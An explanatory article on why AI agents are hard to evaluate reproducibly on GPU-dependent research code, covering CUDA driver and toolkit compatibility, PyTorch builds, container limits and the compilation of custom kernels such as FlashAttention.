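# Why AI agents are hard to test reproducibly on research code that needs GPUs

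## What ties research code to particular hardware?

Machine-learning research code is software that researchers publish with a paper so that others can train or run the model it describes. Much of it needs a GPU (graphics processing unit), a processor that does many arithmetic operations in parallel, and depends on particular software to connect the program to the GPU. An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It runs a command or edits a file, reads the result and chooses its next step, until it declares the task finished or runs out of time. Researchers compare agents using agent benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed grading method.

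An agent's benchmark score on research code depends on the machine as well as on the skill it is meant to measure, because the same repository and commands can work on one GPU server and fail on another. The difference comes from how a GPU program gets from a Python script to the chip.

### What a GPU does

A CPU, the general-purpose processor in every computer, has a modest number of complex cores, while a GPU has far more cores that are simpler. According to the software company Modular's documentation, GPU cores lack features such as branch prediction (guessing which way a program will turn next) but excel at applying one operation to a large body of data. GPUs therefore suit neural network training, which consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers.

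Every application that uses a GPU starts on the CPU, according to NVIDIA's *Programming Model*, an introduction to CUDA, the company's system for programming its GPUs. The CPU code copies data into the GPU's own memory, starts work on the GPU and waits for it to finish. A function that runs on the GPU is called a kernel, which is unrelated to the Linux kernel. Launching a kernel starts many threads, often millions, and each thread uses its position among the others to work out which piece of the data to handle. Threads are grouped into blocks. Each block runs on one of the GPU's streaming multiprocessors, of which there may be tens or hundreds, and the blocks may run in any order.

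Because no block may depend on another having finished, a small GPU can run a kernel a few blocks at a time while a large one runs hundreds at once. This makes CUDA source code fairly portable, but nearly everything around it is not. The model and its data have to fit in GPU memory, so a script tuned for an 80-gigabyte card may run out of memory on a 24-gigabyte one. A kernel will not launch if it needs more registers (the fastest storage on the chip) than a multiprocessor has. Some features exist only on newer chips. Grouping blocks into clusters, for instance, requires compute capability 9.0 or higher (compute capability is NVIDIA's version number for a GPU's instruction set, also written in the form sm_90).

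A downloaded package usually contains GPU code already compiled for certain compute capabilities, without the CUDA source.

### From a line of Python to the chip

Few research scripts launch kernels directly. Most use a framework such as PyTorch, a machine-learning library that supplies ready-made operations. For example, a PyTorch script might use the line `c = a @ b` to multiply two matrices already in GPU memory.

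PyTorch has more than 3,500 built-in operators, counting variants, and matrix multiplication is one of them. *How Does the Dispatcher Work?* (Orenstein, 2026) describes how a component called the dispatcher finds the right implementation for the hardware. Every tensor (PyTorch's word for an array of numbers) carries a set of keys, which record, for example, that it is stored on a CUDA device and that PyTorch should track how to differentiate through it. The dispatcher takes the keys of the inputs, adds any that the surrounding code has switched on, removes those it has already handled, and runs the handler for the highest-ranking key left. That handler may do some bookkeeping and pass the call on. If the script has switched on "autocast," another handler converts the matrices to a lower-precision number format for speed. Eventually only the hardware key remains, and the dispatcher looks up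 the pair "matrix multiply, CUDA" in a table to find a function.

The function is still CPU code. For a matrix product, it typically calls cuBLAS, NVIDIA's linear-algebra library. For the convolutions in image models, it calls another NVIDIA library, cuDNN. The library picks a suitable kernel and launches it through the CUDA runtime. NVIDIA's *The CUDA platform* explains that the runtime is built on a lower-level interface belonging to the driver, which NVIDIA likens to the GPU's operating system. According to NVIDIA's *Why CUDA Compatibility*, the driver has two parts, a library named `libcuda.so` that ordinary programs load and a set of components inside the Linux kernel. The driver finds code in the cuBLAS file that suits the GPU and loads it, and the GPU then does the multiplication. The result stays in GPU memory until something copies it out.

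These layers come from different places and change on different schedules. Downloaded copies of PyTorch are usually compiled for one CUDA version. The CUDA toolkit, which contains the compiler `nvcc` along with headers and libraries, is separate from the driver, and a plain PyTorch script can run on a machine without `nvcc`. But if a repository has its own kernels, someone has to compile them into a native extension, a C++ or CUDA component that a Python package loads when it runs. The extension and PyTorch must use the same application binary interface (ABI), the low-level conventions by which compiled components call each other.

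The layers must also have compatible versions, a condition known as version alignment. *ResearchEnvBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark about setting up research code, describes a stack with Python packages at the top, followed by system libraries, CUDA, the driver and the hardware. Each layer constrains the ones below it, but failures tend to appear at the top as Python error messages. An agent that reads "cannot import module" may therefore have to change something three layers below the import.

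Some research code cannot run on a CPU. The dispatcher's table has an entry for each pair of operator and hardware key, and a research group that writes a custom operator may fill in only the CUDA entry. Wang and Zhang's group allow for this in their grading by skipping the CPU check for any repository without an entry point (the script that starts its real training or inference) that can run on a CPU alone.

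Other repositories are written for several GPUs. In distributed data parallelism (DDP), each GPU holds a copy of the model, processes its own share of the data and averages its gradients, the computed corrections to the model, with those of the other GPUs. In PyTorch's version, one process first broadcasts its copy of the model so that all processes start from the same state. On NVIDIA hardware, the processes then usually exchange gradients through NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication among GPUs.

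### What the agent has to do

An invented task shows how a benchmark turns all this into a score. The instruction reads: "Set up this repository so that `train.py` runs on the GPU. Do not change the files that came with it." The repository trains a small image model and includes one custom CUDA kernel. The agent starts in a container, which packages software with its own file system and runs in isolation but uses the host machine's Linux kernel and GPU driver. This container has Ubuntu Linux, the repository and access to one GPU, but not PyTorch or the CUDA toolkit. The agent has 40 minutes to complete the task.

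The agent reads the README, installs PyTorch and starts `train.py`, which stops at once because a module, the custom kernel, is missing. The agent installs a toolkit, compiles the kernel and tries a smoke test, a short run that checks whether the code works at all. The loss goes down for a few steps, and the agent declares the task done. A verifier script that the agent has never seen then runs `train.py` on 64 images for three training steps, checks that the GPU did the work and that a new, non-empty model file exists, and records 1 for success or 0 for failure.

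*DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) sets time budgets of 10 to 60 minutes. One of its verifiers runs a paper's own training script, cut down to 64 examples and three optimizer steps, then checks for a file that only the paper's distinctive method would write. An environment in which the package merely imports will therefore fail. The *ResearchEnvBench* container comes with a working driver and two GPUs, whereas *DeployBench* gives the agent a bare cloud machine with no driver and forbids Docker, the most common container software. Getting a repository running is a bigger job in *DeployBench* because less of the stack is fixed in advance and the agent has to install the driver too.

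*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic, defines a trial as one attempt at a task and the outcome as the final state of the environment, regardless of what the agent reports. If an agent writes that training works, the verifier still has to check whether it does.

Harbor's *Task Structure* describes the files that make up a task in Harbor, a framework for running agent tasks. Each task has an instruction file, a recipe for the container image, a test script that must write a reward file, and a configuration file for time limits, CPU count, memory, and the number and type of GPUs. The sample configuration lists two GPU types from different generations, the H100 (compute capability 9.0) and the A100 (8.0), and has no line for a driver version. A designer who copied it and only asked for one GPU would leave both the GPU type and the driver version unspecified.

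### Why a container settles less on a GPU

For ordinary bug fixing, a container controls almost everything that affects the results. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, gives an agent a problem report from a real Python project and asks for a fix. According to the research group Epoch AI, each task has its own Docker image, which captures the repository just before the real fix went in. The grader runs the project's tests to check that the failing ones now pass and the others still do. The image contains the Python version, the packages and the source code. The Linux kernel and the CPU are outside it, but their interfaces to ordinary Python code are so stable that changing them rarely affects the tests. The container therefore comes close to giving the consistent results across platforms that SWE-bench's *Evaluation Harness Reference* promises, although Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure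 noise in agentic coding evals* reports that scores crept up when the containers had more memory.

A container image for GPU code cannot include everything the code needs to run. Isambard, a British supercomputing service, recommends NVIDIA's ready-made images because they bundle matching versions of the toolkit, NCCL, cuDNN and the framework. These images leave out the driver, because part of it runs inside the Linux kernel and a container uses its host's kernel. NVIDIA (2025) tells users of its container software to install the driver on the host, and adds that the host does not need the toolkit. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes a small program that injects the chosen GPU devices and the support for them after the container is created but before it starts.

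For the invented task, the stack at the moment of grading looks like this:

| Layer | What it is here | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Research code | `train.py` and its settings | The benchmark, in the image |
| Native extension | The custom kernel, once compiled | The agent |
| Framework | PyTorch, precompiled for one CUDA version | The agent |
| CUDA toolkit and libraries | `nvcc`, cuBLAS, cuDNN | The agent |
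| Driver | `libcuda.so` and components in the Linux kernel | The host machine |
| GPU | One card, with its memory and compute capability | The host machine |

If a second laboratory runs the same image on a host with an older driver or a newer card, the bottom two rows change even though the files in the image do not. The correct choices for the agent in the middle rows may then change too.

### Three things "reproducible" can mean

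People use the word for the environment, for the program's output and for the agent's score, and the three can come apart.

An environment is reproducible if someone else can assemble the same layers and the program runs. In the invented task, that means a second person could follow the agent's commands on another machine and get `train.py` to start. Mismatched versions can prevent this, and so can compiling custom kernels, which requires a toolkit compatible with both the framework and the GPU. Distributed training also requires communication among several GPUs to work.

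A program's output is reproducible if running it again gives the same numbers. This requires rebuilding the environment, and even then the numbers can vary between GPUs. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026) warns that identical results are not guaranteed across releases or platforms, or between a CPU and a GPU, even with the same random seeds. Users can only reduce the sources of variation for one platform, device and release, which often slows the program. Whether this matters for a benchmark depends on the verifier. The verifier in the invented task only checks for a new model file, so a difference in the fourth decimal place of the loss would not affect the result. If it required 90 percent accuracy, a run near that threshold could pass on one GPU and fail on another.

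The agent's score is the hardest to repeat, partly because agents themselves vary. According to Anthropic's guide, a task that an agent passed on one run might fail on the next. If an agent solves the invented task half the time, two single trials will disagree half the time, even when nothing is wrong on either machine. Separating the machine's effect from that variation takes many trials, and each one occupies a GPU, so the cost of hardware itself becomes a threat to reproducibility.

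The machine also affects the agent while it works. Suppose the custom kernel compiles in 15 minutes on one host and in 45 on another with fewer CPU cores. The same agent issuing the same commands then succeeds on the first and runs out of time on the second. Anthropic argues in its study of infrastructure noise that agents with different resources and time limits are not taking the same test. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, has version numbers that reflect this. Its maintainers regrade old trials after a change to the verifier, but rerun every trial after a change to the agent's time, CPU or memory. Timing noise also directly distorts the grade when the score is a speedup, meaning the running time of a baseline divided by that of the agent's code.

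## Why must the driver, CUDA, the framework and the GPU match?

A GPU program can fail because the host's driver is too old for it, or because its files contain no code that the GPU can run. Both failures appear as Python errors, but upgrading the driver fixes only the first, because an upgrade can't add the missing GPU code to a library. An agent that confuses the two can use all its time changing the wrong part of the software stack.

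### Which CUDA versions a driver can run

Each CUDA release has a companion driver, but users can mix versions. According to NVIDIA, a program runs without further conditions if the driver is newer than the program's CUDA version. An older driver also works, with some restrictions, if it belongs to the same major version (the 12 in 12.8). If the driver belongs to an earlier major version, the program needs an extra package.

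NVIDIA's *Minor Version Compatibility* sets the minimum driver version at 450 for CUDA 11, 525 for CUDA 12 and 580 for CUDA 13. Under the older, stricter rules, every minor release brought a new minimum, so moving from CUDA 10.0 to 10.1 meant replacing driver 410.48 with 418.39 or later.

On a host with driver 535, the companion of CUDA 12.2, the current rules work out like this:

| CUDA version of the program | Result on driver 535 |
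|---|---|
| 11.8 | Runs |
| 12.8 | Runs, but without some newer features |
| 13.0 | Fails, unless the GPU qualifies for the extra package and someone has installed it |

Some CUDA functions need support from both the toolkit and the driver, so the CUDA 12.8 program may import and run for a while before it calls one of these functions and stops.

For the CUDA 13.0 program, the extra package supplies a newer copy of `libcuda.so`, while the driver components inside the Linux kernel stay the same. NVIDIA's *Forward Compatibility* limits this to data-center GPUs, Jetson boards and selected RTX cards. The supported pairs of package and driver are also irregular. For example, the CUDA 13.5 package works with drivers 535 and 580 but not with 570 or 590.

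Two machines with the same driver can therefore behave differently. In *Minimum Required Driver Version for cuda 12.6*, a thread on NVIDIA's forum, a user describes running a CUDA 12.6 program on several machines that all had driver 535.183.01. The ones with an RTX 2060 and a GTX 1060, both consumer cards, failed with the message "forward compatibility attempted on non supported HW." The minimum driver for CUDA 12 is 525, so the program should not have needed forward compatibility. According to NVIDIA, this error occurs when a system is set up for forward compatibility but its GPU doesn't support it. A compatibility library left in the search path could have caused it.

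`nvidia-smi`, the command people usually run to inspect a GPU, prints the driver's CUDA version, which can differ from the installed toolkit's. NVIDIA gives an example in which `nvidia-smi` prints 11.0 while a test program uses CUDA 11.1 without a problem. An agent that mistakes the printed version for the toolkit's may try to repair a working system.

### Machine code and PTX

A compiled library must also support the machine's GPU. The compiler `nvcc` translates CUDA C++ into PTX, an assembly language that no chip runs directly, and then translates the PTX into machine code for a particular compute capability. A library can contain machine code for several capabilities, PTX, or both. When a program starts, it loads the version best suited to that GPU.

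Machine code runs only on GPUs with the same major version of compute capability and an equal or higher minor version. NVIDIA explains that code for 8.6 runs on GPUs with capability 8.6 or 8.9, but not on 8.0 or 9.0. PTX can also run on later major versions, because the driver compiles it for the GPU. PTX made for capability 8.0 can run on a 12.0 GPU, even though that GPU did not exist when the developer built the library. In *Compatibility of older CUDA versions with RTX 5090 (Blackwell)*, a thread on NVIDIA's forum, a user asked whether older CUDA programs would run on an RTX 5090, which has capability 12.0. The reply was that it depends on how the developer compiled them.

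This flexibility slows startup, because the driver has to compile the PTX before the kernels can run. The driver caches the result, but discards the cache after a driver upgrade. A benchmark that gives each trial a fresh container will probably start each one with an empty cache, so the delay recurs in each trial and counts against the agent's time limit.

The driver compiles PTX, and an older driver can't compile PTX from a newer toolkit. A program that relies on PTX can therefore fail even on a host whose driver meets the official minimum for the program's CUDA version. For example, the CUDA 12.8 program in the table above would fail on driver 535 if it contained only PTX.

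Some developers give up portability for speed. `nvcc` can build for `sm_90a`, a variant of capability 9.0 that gives access to extra hardware features, mostly related to Tensor Cores (the GPU's matrix-multiplication units). According to NVIDIA, code built this way, including PTX, runs only on GPUs of capability 9.0. Kernels in a research repository that are tuned for the H100 in this way can't run on any other generation of GPU.

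### How a PyTorch build ties CUDA to the GPU

Most people install PyTorch as a wheel, a Python package file that contains compiled code. Each release has separate builds for a few CUDA versions, marked by suffixes such as `+cu128` for CUDA 12.8. Every build includes code for a fixed list of GPU generations.

PyTorch's *Release Compatibility Matrix* gives the lists for versions 2.9 and 2.10. On ordinary x86 machines they are:

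| GPU generation | Compute capability | CUDA 12.6 build | CUDA 12.8 build | CUDA 13.0 build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxwell, Pascal | 5.0, 6.0 | Yes | No | No |
| Volta | 7.0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Turing, Ampere, Hopper | 7.5 to 9.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Blackwell | 10.0, 12.0 | No | Yes | Yes |

"PyTorch 2.10" doesn't fully describe an environment, because the same release works or fails on a given card depending on the build. PyTorch's *CUDA toolkit version and architecture support update* warned users about this when version 2.8 came out. It also mentions the need to limit file sizes, which grow with each GPU generation a build supports. Only the CUDA 13.0 build includes PTX, and only on Linux, so the other two builds can't run on GPU generations later than those they were compiled for.

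The set of available PyTorch builds keeps changing. The release schedule lists seven PyTorch versions for 2026, up from four in 2025. According to PyTorch's *Introducing CUDA 13.2 and Deprecating CUDA 12.8 (Release 2.12)*, the developers dropped the CUDA 12.8 build because CUDA 13.0 had become stable and CUDA 12.6 could support the older GPUs. This simplified their work but removed a build that supported both Volta and Blackwell. By version 2.14, no published build could run on both a V100 (Volta) and an RTX 5090 (Blackwell).

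PyTorch's *Notice* (2026) then announced that 2.14 would be the last version with any CUDA 12 builds. From 2.15, owners of Maxwell, Pascal and Volta cards have to stay on an older release or compile PyTorch themselves. PyTorch especially requested comments from V100 users, since the V100 is the most widely deployed of these cards.

NVIDIA's *Navigating GPU Architecture Support* explains that the CUDA 13.0 compiler can no longer build for GPUs with a compute capability below 7.5, such as the V100, and that driver 580 is the last branch to support them. NVIDIA plans to maintain that branch until mid-2028. A laboratory that runs a benchmark on V100s can therefore keep using its old environments for now, but it can't upgrade past driver 580, and repositories that require the newest PyTorch will increasingly fail there.

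### An old repository on a new GPU

Suppose a repository from late 2023 requires `torch==2.1.0`, and a benchmark runs it on a machine with an RTX 5090 and driver 580. PyTorch published version 2.1 for CUDA 11.8 and 12.1, and the agent installs the CUDA 12.1 build. Driver 580 is newer than CUDA 12.1, so the two are compatible. PyTorch imports normally and detects the GPU.

It then warns that "CUDA capability sm_120 is not compatible with the current PyTorch installation." The first operation that launches a kernel crashes with "no kernel image is available for execution on the device." The wording comes from *Is there a PyTorch build that supports NVIDIA RTX 5090*, a forum thread started by a user with that card and a CUDA 12.6 build whose highest capability was 9.0. Machine code for 9.0 can't run on a 12.0 GPU, and the crash means the build had no usable PTX either.

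An agent might notice that the README lists CUDA 12.1 while `nvidia-smi` reports 13.0, and try to install a driver from 2023. The difference is harmless, because the newer driver already runs CUDA 12.1 programs. The 2023 driver wouldn't help, because it is older than the RTX 5090 and can't operate it. In a container, the agent usually can't replace the driver anyway. Installing a newer CUDA toolkit doesn't help either, because it doesn't change the kernels in the PyTorch wheel.

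The missing code has to come from a different PyTorch build. The reply in *Support for NVIDIA RTX 5090 (CUDA SM_120)* describes the builds from 2.1 to 2.5 as too old and recommends any build that uses CUDA 12.8 or later. PyTorch 2.7, released in April 2025, was the first version with a CUDA 12.8 build, but it also came in builds for CUDA 11.8 and 12.6. An agent that upgrades to 2.7 but picks the CUDA 12.6 build will get the same crash and may wrongly conclude that upgrading doesn't work.

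Even if the agent installs the right build, it has moved the repository from PyTorch 2.1 to 2.7, which was released a year and a half later. Version 2.1 supports Python 3.8 to 3.11, while 2.7 needs at least 3.9, so a repository set up for Python 3.8 also needs a newer Python, and perhaps new versions of its other packages. Any native extension compiled against 2.1 has to be recompiled.

The repository's own code may also stop working. In *RTX 5050 (sm_120) Support Timeline*, a user with another Blackwell card reports that PyTorch 2.5.1 fails with the "no kernel image" error, while 2.9.1 fails with security errors when loading models. The security errors probably occur because PyTorch 2.6 made `torch.load` stricter by default. Saved models can contain arbitrary Python objects, which are a security risk, and newer versions reject most such objects unless the caller explicitly allows them, which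 old research code often doesn't do.

An agent that is allowed to edit the repository can usually fix such a line in a minute once it understands the error. If the instructions forbid edits, the agent has to work around the problem without changing the repository, or compile PyTorch 2.1 for the new GPU, which may mean patching old source code to work with a newer compiler. None of this would be necessary on an A100, which PyTorch 2.1 supports. A benchmark that didn't specify the GPU type would therefore require some agents to port old code when others only had to do an ordinary installation.

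### What a container image leaves open

Since a container image includes neither the driver nor the GPU, it can stop working without any change to its contents.

*Docker image `vllm/vllm-openai:v0.9.0` doesn't work on 5090* documents a simple case involving a ready-made image from the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. A user tried the image on an RTX 5090 with a model that worked on an RTX 4090 and an RTX 6000 Ada. The run failed with the same "no kernel image" error because the image had no kernels for the new GPU generation. The advice in the thread was to build a new image.

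A research group can avoid much of this by controlling the hosts as well. In Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Adapter Layer for Research Computing*, a team at RMIT University in Melbourne describes a small cluster for research students. Every GPU workstation has an NVIDIA RTX A5000, and the hosts run driver 580.126.09, which supports CUDA up to 13.0. The team maintains three PyTorch images for them:

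| Image | CUDA runtime | PyTorch | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| `pytorch-2x-cu121` | 12.1 | 2.10 | 3.10 |
| `pytorch-2x-cu124` | 12.4 | 2.10 | 3.10 |
| `pytorch-2x-cu130` | 13.0 | 2.10 | 3.10 |

The driver can run all three CUDA versions because none exceeds the hosts' maximum. The table has no GPU column because the workstations all have the same card. Anyone who copied the images to a cluster with different GPUs would have to add a GPU column.

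The table doesn't show which CUDA version PyTorch was built for in the first two images. PyTorch published version 2.10 for CUDA 12.6, 12.8 and 13.0, but not for 12.1 or 12.4. Either the team compiled its own PyTorch for these images, or the images contain a build for a different CUDA version from the one in their names. A mismatched build can work well, because PyTorch's wheels normally include their own CUDA libraries. But the mismatch would matter to an agent that had to compile an extension in one of these images, so a benchmark should record the CUDA versions of the PyTorch build and the toolkit separately.

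Li and colleagues introduced the images because initially identical machines kept diverging as students installed packages and updated drivers. An experiment could then fail after a system update even though its code had not changed. Now, when the team deploys a new driver, it publishes a new set of images and keeps the old ones available.

It also proposes an automatic check each time a workspace starts, with a target of at least 99 percent passing. The check looks at the driver and CUDA versions, then imports the framework. This would catch an unexpected driver update, but importing PyTorch doesn't launch a kernel, so an image without code for the GPU could pass, just as PyTorch 2.1 imports without trouble on the RTX 5090. Multiplying two small matrices on the GPU would be a better test and take hardly any longer.

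### How common mismatches are

Two 2026 studies of bug reports suggest that incompatible environments are among the main reasons GPU software fails. *An Empirical Study of Issues in GPU Kernel Libraries for LLM Systems* (Gao, Bi and colleagues, 2026) examined seven open-source libraries that supply kernels for language models. The researchers collected 9,099 GitHub issues, the latest from July 2026, and narrowed them down to 3,181 closed reports of concrete failures. They sampled 300 of these in proportion to each library's share, replacing any report whose cause remained unclear. Two of the researchers labelled all 300 independently, with high agreement (Cohen's kappa was 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give).

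The runtime environment was at fault in 100 of the 300 reports. Software incompatibility accounted for 76 of those, making it the most common of the study's 15 causes. Hardware incompatibility accounted for the other 24. The study counts problems with compilers and build settings separately.

One of the software cases involved FlashAttention, a library of fast kernels for the attention step in language models. The user had CUDA 11.6 on the host, but the installed PyTorch build was for CUDA 11.3, which was too old for FlashAttention. The same input worked once the user switched to a PyTorch build for CUDA 11.6. In a hardware case, a user installed the bitsandbytes library on a V100 without trouble, but its 8-bit matrix multiplication failed. The V100 lacks the circuits for that operation, so no combination of software versions would have fixed the failure.

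In *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 705 confirmed failures that people reported when fine-tuning or running open models on their own machines. Environment faults caused 45.7 percent of the failures, and users' configuration mistakes caused 25.4 percent. To find these failures, the researchers collected all 5,302 issues from the official DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen repositories up to April 2025, narrowed them to 2,176 with a keyword search, and then read through those twice. Two people from a team of six labelled each failure, with agreement (kappa) above 0.92.

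The symptoms in this study suggest that importing packages can miss many environment faults. These faults account for 45.7 percent of the 705 failures, or about 322, but only 34 of the 705 were build errors and 11 were import errors. At least 277 environment faults must therefore have shown up in some other way, after the installation had apparently succeeded.

Both percentages are shares of reported failures, so they don't show how likely an installation is to fail. People file reports when they hit a problem they can't fix, and nobody counts the installations that work. A few projects also account for much of the totals. Qwen supplied 449 of the 705 failures, and bitsandbytes supplied 47 of the 82 deployment failures in the kernel-library sample. The two studies also define their categories differently, so the gap between 33 and 46 percent probably means little.

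### When an installation removes GPU support

A mismatch can also appear halfway through a task, without an error message. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce the results of published papers, describes a case involving the model Muse Spark 1.2. The agent was working on a paper about Toto, a forecasting model, and had already installed PyTorch 2.13.0 for CUDA 12.9. When it then installed the Toto repository, the installer resolved the dependencies and replaced PyTorch 2.13.0 with a build of 2.7.0 that had no GPU support. The replacement appeared in the log among dozens of other package changes, and the command finished successfully.

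The agent's next command happened to print the PyTorch version and check whether a GPU was available. The output was `2.7.0+cpu` and `False`. The agent reinstalled version 2.7.0 from PyTorch's own download site, choosing the CUDA 12.8 build, and went on to reproduce the paper's result. Without that check it might have lost hours, because many research scripts fall back to the CPU when they find no GPU. The experiment could have started normally and then run too slowly to finish.

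This can happen because a Python requirement such as `torch==2.7.0` doesn't specify a CUDA build. A wheel's file name identifies the Python version, the operating system and the type of CPU, but has no standard field for the GPU. PyTorch works around this by keeping its CUDA builds at separate download addresses, and an installer takes the default wheel unless it is pointed to one of them. The benchmark ran on GH200 machines, which have Arm processors, and the default 2.7.0 wheel for Arm evidently had no GPU code.

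In the same benchmark, another agent, MiniMax-M2.7, had eight runs fail on build and dependency problems even though the papers' code, data and model weights were public. Five of the eight failed because packages had no prebuilt wheels for Arm processors. A list of GPUs and drivers would not have revealed this problem, so a benchmark's hardware description should also include the type of CPU.

Wheel variants are an attempt to fix the packaging side. They would extend the wheel format so that each build includes a description of the hardware it supports. An installer could then detect the machine's GPU and driver and choose a suitable build. PyTorch 2.8 included wheel variants as an experimental feature in the summer of 2025, but they do not seem to have replaced manual selection. In September 2026, PyTorch was still giving users an installation command with the CUDA version in the download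 address and advising them to check its website for the current list of builds.

Automatic selection could have prevented the Toto incident if a suitable Arm build was available in the new format. It wouldn't help the 2023 repository on the RTX 5090, because PyTorch never published a version 2.1 build for that card. The same installation command could also fetch different files on different machines, so benchmark designers would need to record which build each agent received.

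## What goes wrong when custom CUDA kernels must be compiled?

The right PyTorch build includes PyTorch's own kernels already compiled, but a repository's custom CUDA kernels must still be compiled into a native extension that matches the PyTorch build, the Python version and the GPU. Any step can fail, and some failures appear only after the build finishes without an error.

### Why repositories have their own kernels

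Xu and Gawarecki (2026), who work on PyTorch at Meta, explain in *How to Write C++ Extensions in 2026* that researchers usually write an extension when none of PyTorch's operators does what they need, when they want to use the features of particular hardware, or when they want more speed. Their slides use the example of `a * b + c`. Plain PyTorch runs separate kernels for the multiplication and the addition, so it writes the product to GPU memory and then reads it back. A custom kernel can do both operations in one pass.

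FlashAttention applies the same idea to the attention step in language models. Attention compares every position in a text with every other, so the standard method stores a table that grows with the square of the text's length. FlashAttention computes the table in pieces and never stores all of it. According to *Flash Attention*, the package's page on PyPI (Python's public package index), this cuts memory use about tenfold for sequences of 2,000 tokens and about twentyfold for 4,000.

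### From source code to a shared library

An agent that needs FlashAttention will probably start with `pip install flash-attn`. Python's installer, pip, normally builds a package in a temporary environment that doesn't include the packages already on the machine. FlashAttention's build script needs PyTorch, and Gao and colleagues describe a bug report in which the installation failed because the temporary environment didn't have it. The official command therefore adds `--no-build-isolation`, which makes pip build the package in the existing environment.

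The build script then looks for `nvcc`. Most such scripts use a PyTorch tool whose documentation, *torch.utils.cpp_extension*, warns that installing PyTorch does not install any compilers. The tool searches the usual places for a CUDA toolkit, and the user can set `CUDA_HOME` if the search fails. "nvcc not found" is a common error, and Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *How to Install Flash-Attention* recommends fixing it by installing the toolkit or starting from a container image that includes it.

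Next, the tool compares the toolkit's CUDA version with the one PyTorch was compiled for. PyTorch's source code issues only a warning if the minor versions differ, with the comment that this probably won't matter, but it stops the build if the difference is larger.

An agent can get past this check in a way that makes things worse. In *Detected CUDA version (11.7) mismatches the version that was used to compile*, a thread on PyTorch's forum, a user had toolkit 11.7 and a PyTorch build for CUDA 10.2. Installing toolkit 10.2 would have made the versions agree, but the result could not have worked because the user's Ampere GPU needs CUDA 11 or later. The answer in the thread was to replace PyTorch instead, with a warning that a third-party library may require a specific PyTorch version and download the wrong build in the background.

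The tool also compiles for specific GPU generations. By default, it produces machine code for every GPU visible during the build and adds PTX for later generations. An extension built on an A100 will therefore also run on an H100, but one built on an H100 will not run on an A100, because neither its machine code nor its PTX works on older generations.

Compiling kernels while building a container image can fail because `docker build` normally runs without access to a GPU. In *CUDA Initialization in cuda docker container*, a thread on NVIDIA's forum, a user's build failed with "list index out of range." The tool had listed the visible GPUs, found none, and then tried to add PTX to the last entry of the empty list. The same installation command worked once the container was running. Users can avoid the problem by setting `TORCH_CUDA_ARCH_LIST`, for instance to `8.0 9.0`, but then nothing checks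 the list against the machine that will run the code.

Compilation uses two compilers, the system's C++ compiler for ordinary source files and `nvcc` for the CUDA ones. Either can reject code that a different version of the same compiler accepts. Some versions of `nvcc` crash while compiling FlashAttention-3, which is for the H100, according to PyTorch's *Flash Attention 3 Wheels*. A linker then joins the compiled files into one shared library, and usually fails only if it can't find a CUDA library that the code needs.

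### Errors that appear on import

When Python loads the shared library, the operating system has to connect it to PyTorch's compiled code by looking up the name of each PyTorch function the library calls. C++ compilers encode a function's argument types in its name, so the same function can have different names in two builds of PyTorch.

Text strings are a common source of this trouble. The GNU C++ library has two versions of its string type, an older one and one introduced with the C++11 standard. If PyTorch uses one and the extension uses the other, the extension refers to names that PyTorch doesn't have, and the import fails with "undefined symbol" followed by a long encoded name. The linker doesn't catch this because a shared library can leave names for the loader to resolve later.

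A new PyTorch version can cause the same error by changing or removing a function. It can also keep a function's name but change how PyTorch arranges data in memory, in which case the extension may load normally and then crash or read the wrong values. So replacing PyTorch halfway through a task, as the installer did in the Toto case, can break an extension that had been working. The extension then has to be rebuilt against the new PyTorch, even though its source code has not changed.

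The names of precompiled packages show how much has to match. Hugging Face's *flash-attn prebuilt wheels (Linux x86_64)* lists a FlashAttention file whose name ends in `cu12torch2.6cxx11abiFALSE-cp310-cp310-linux_x86_64.whl`:

| Part of the name | What it has to match | Does pip check it? |
|---|---|---|
| `cu12` | The major CUDA version of the PyTorch build | No |
| `torch2.6` | The PyTorch version | No |
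| `cxx11abiFALSE` | The string type that PyTorch uses | No |
| `cp310` | Python 3.10 | Yes |
| `linux_x86_64` | The operating system and type of CPU | Yes |

An agent that picks a file for the wrong PyTorch version can therefore install it without an error and discover the mismatch only on import. The file name includes no information about the GPU.

PyTorch's developers have been trying to reduce these combinations. Xu and Gawarecki explain that a project traditionally needed a separate binary for each pair of PyTorch and Python versions. They recommend using a limited set of functions that PyTorch's developers promise to keep stable, so that one binary works with PyTorch 2.10 and later. FlashAttention-3, xFormers and torchaudio already use this stable interface, and vLLM was moving to it. This won't help with a repository that requires PyTorch 2.1, and the binary still has to contain code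 for the right GPU.

### How long FlashAttention takes to build

According to PyPI, compiling FlashAttention takes three to five minutes on a machine with 64 CPU cores. It takes about two hours without Ninja, a build program that compiles many files at once. A missing Ninja is easy to overlook because PyTorch's tool switches to the slow method without it. Gao and colleagues describe a user who thought the installation had frozen when it was compiling files one by one. FlashAttention's maintainer fixed this by adding Ninja to the build requirements.

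Compiling in parallel takes a lot of memory. PyTorch's tool starts two more jobs than the machine has CPU cores, and each FlashAttention job can use several gigabytes. FlashAttention's PyPI page warns that machines with many cores and less than 96 gigabytes of memory may run out, and recommends limiting jobs with `MAX_JOBS`. zwa (2026), in *[Solved] python-flash-attn gobbles up 64GB of ram during compilation*, reported on the Arch Linux forum in February that a build had used all 64 gigabytes of memory and crashed the terminal. The user had set `MAX_JOBS=4`, apparently without effect.

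Running fewer parallel jobs also makes the build take longer. A build that takes two hours with one job takes at least half an hour with four, which would leave at most ten minutes for everything else in the hypothetical 40-minute task.

In *Installing flash-attn without compiling it*, Willison describes giving up on a build after an hour and a half on a rented A100. Compilation runs on the CPU, so the A100 didn't speed it up and sat idle while the rental charges grew. Mila, a research institute in Montreal, tells users of its cluster to build FlashAttention in a separate job rather than on the shared login machines.

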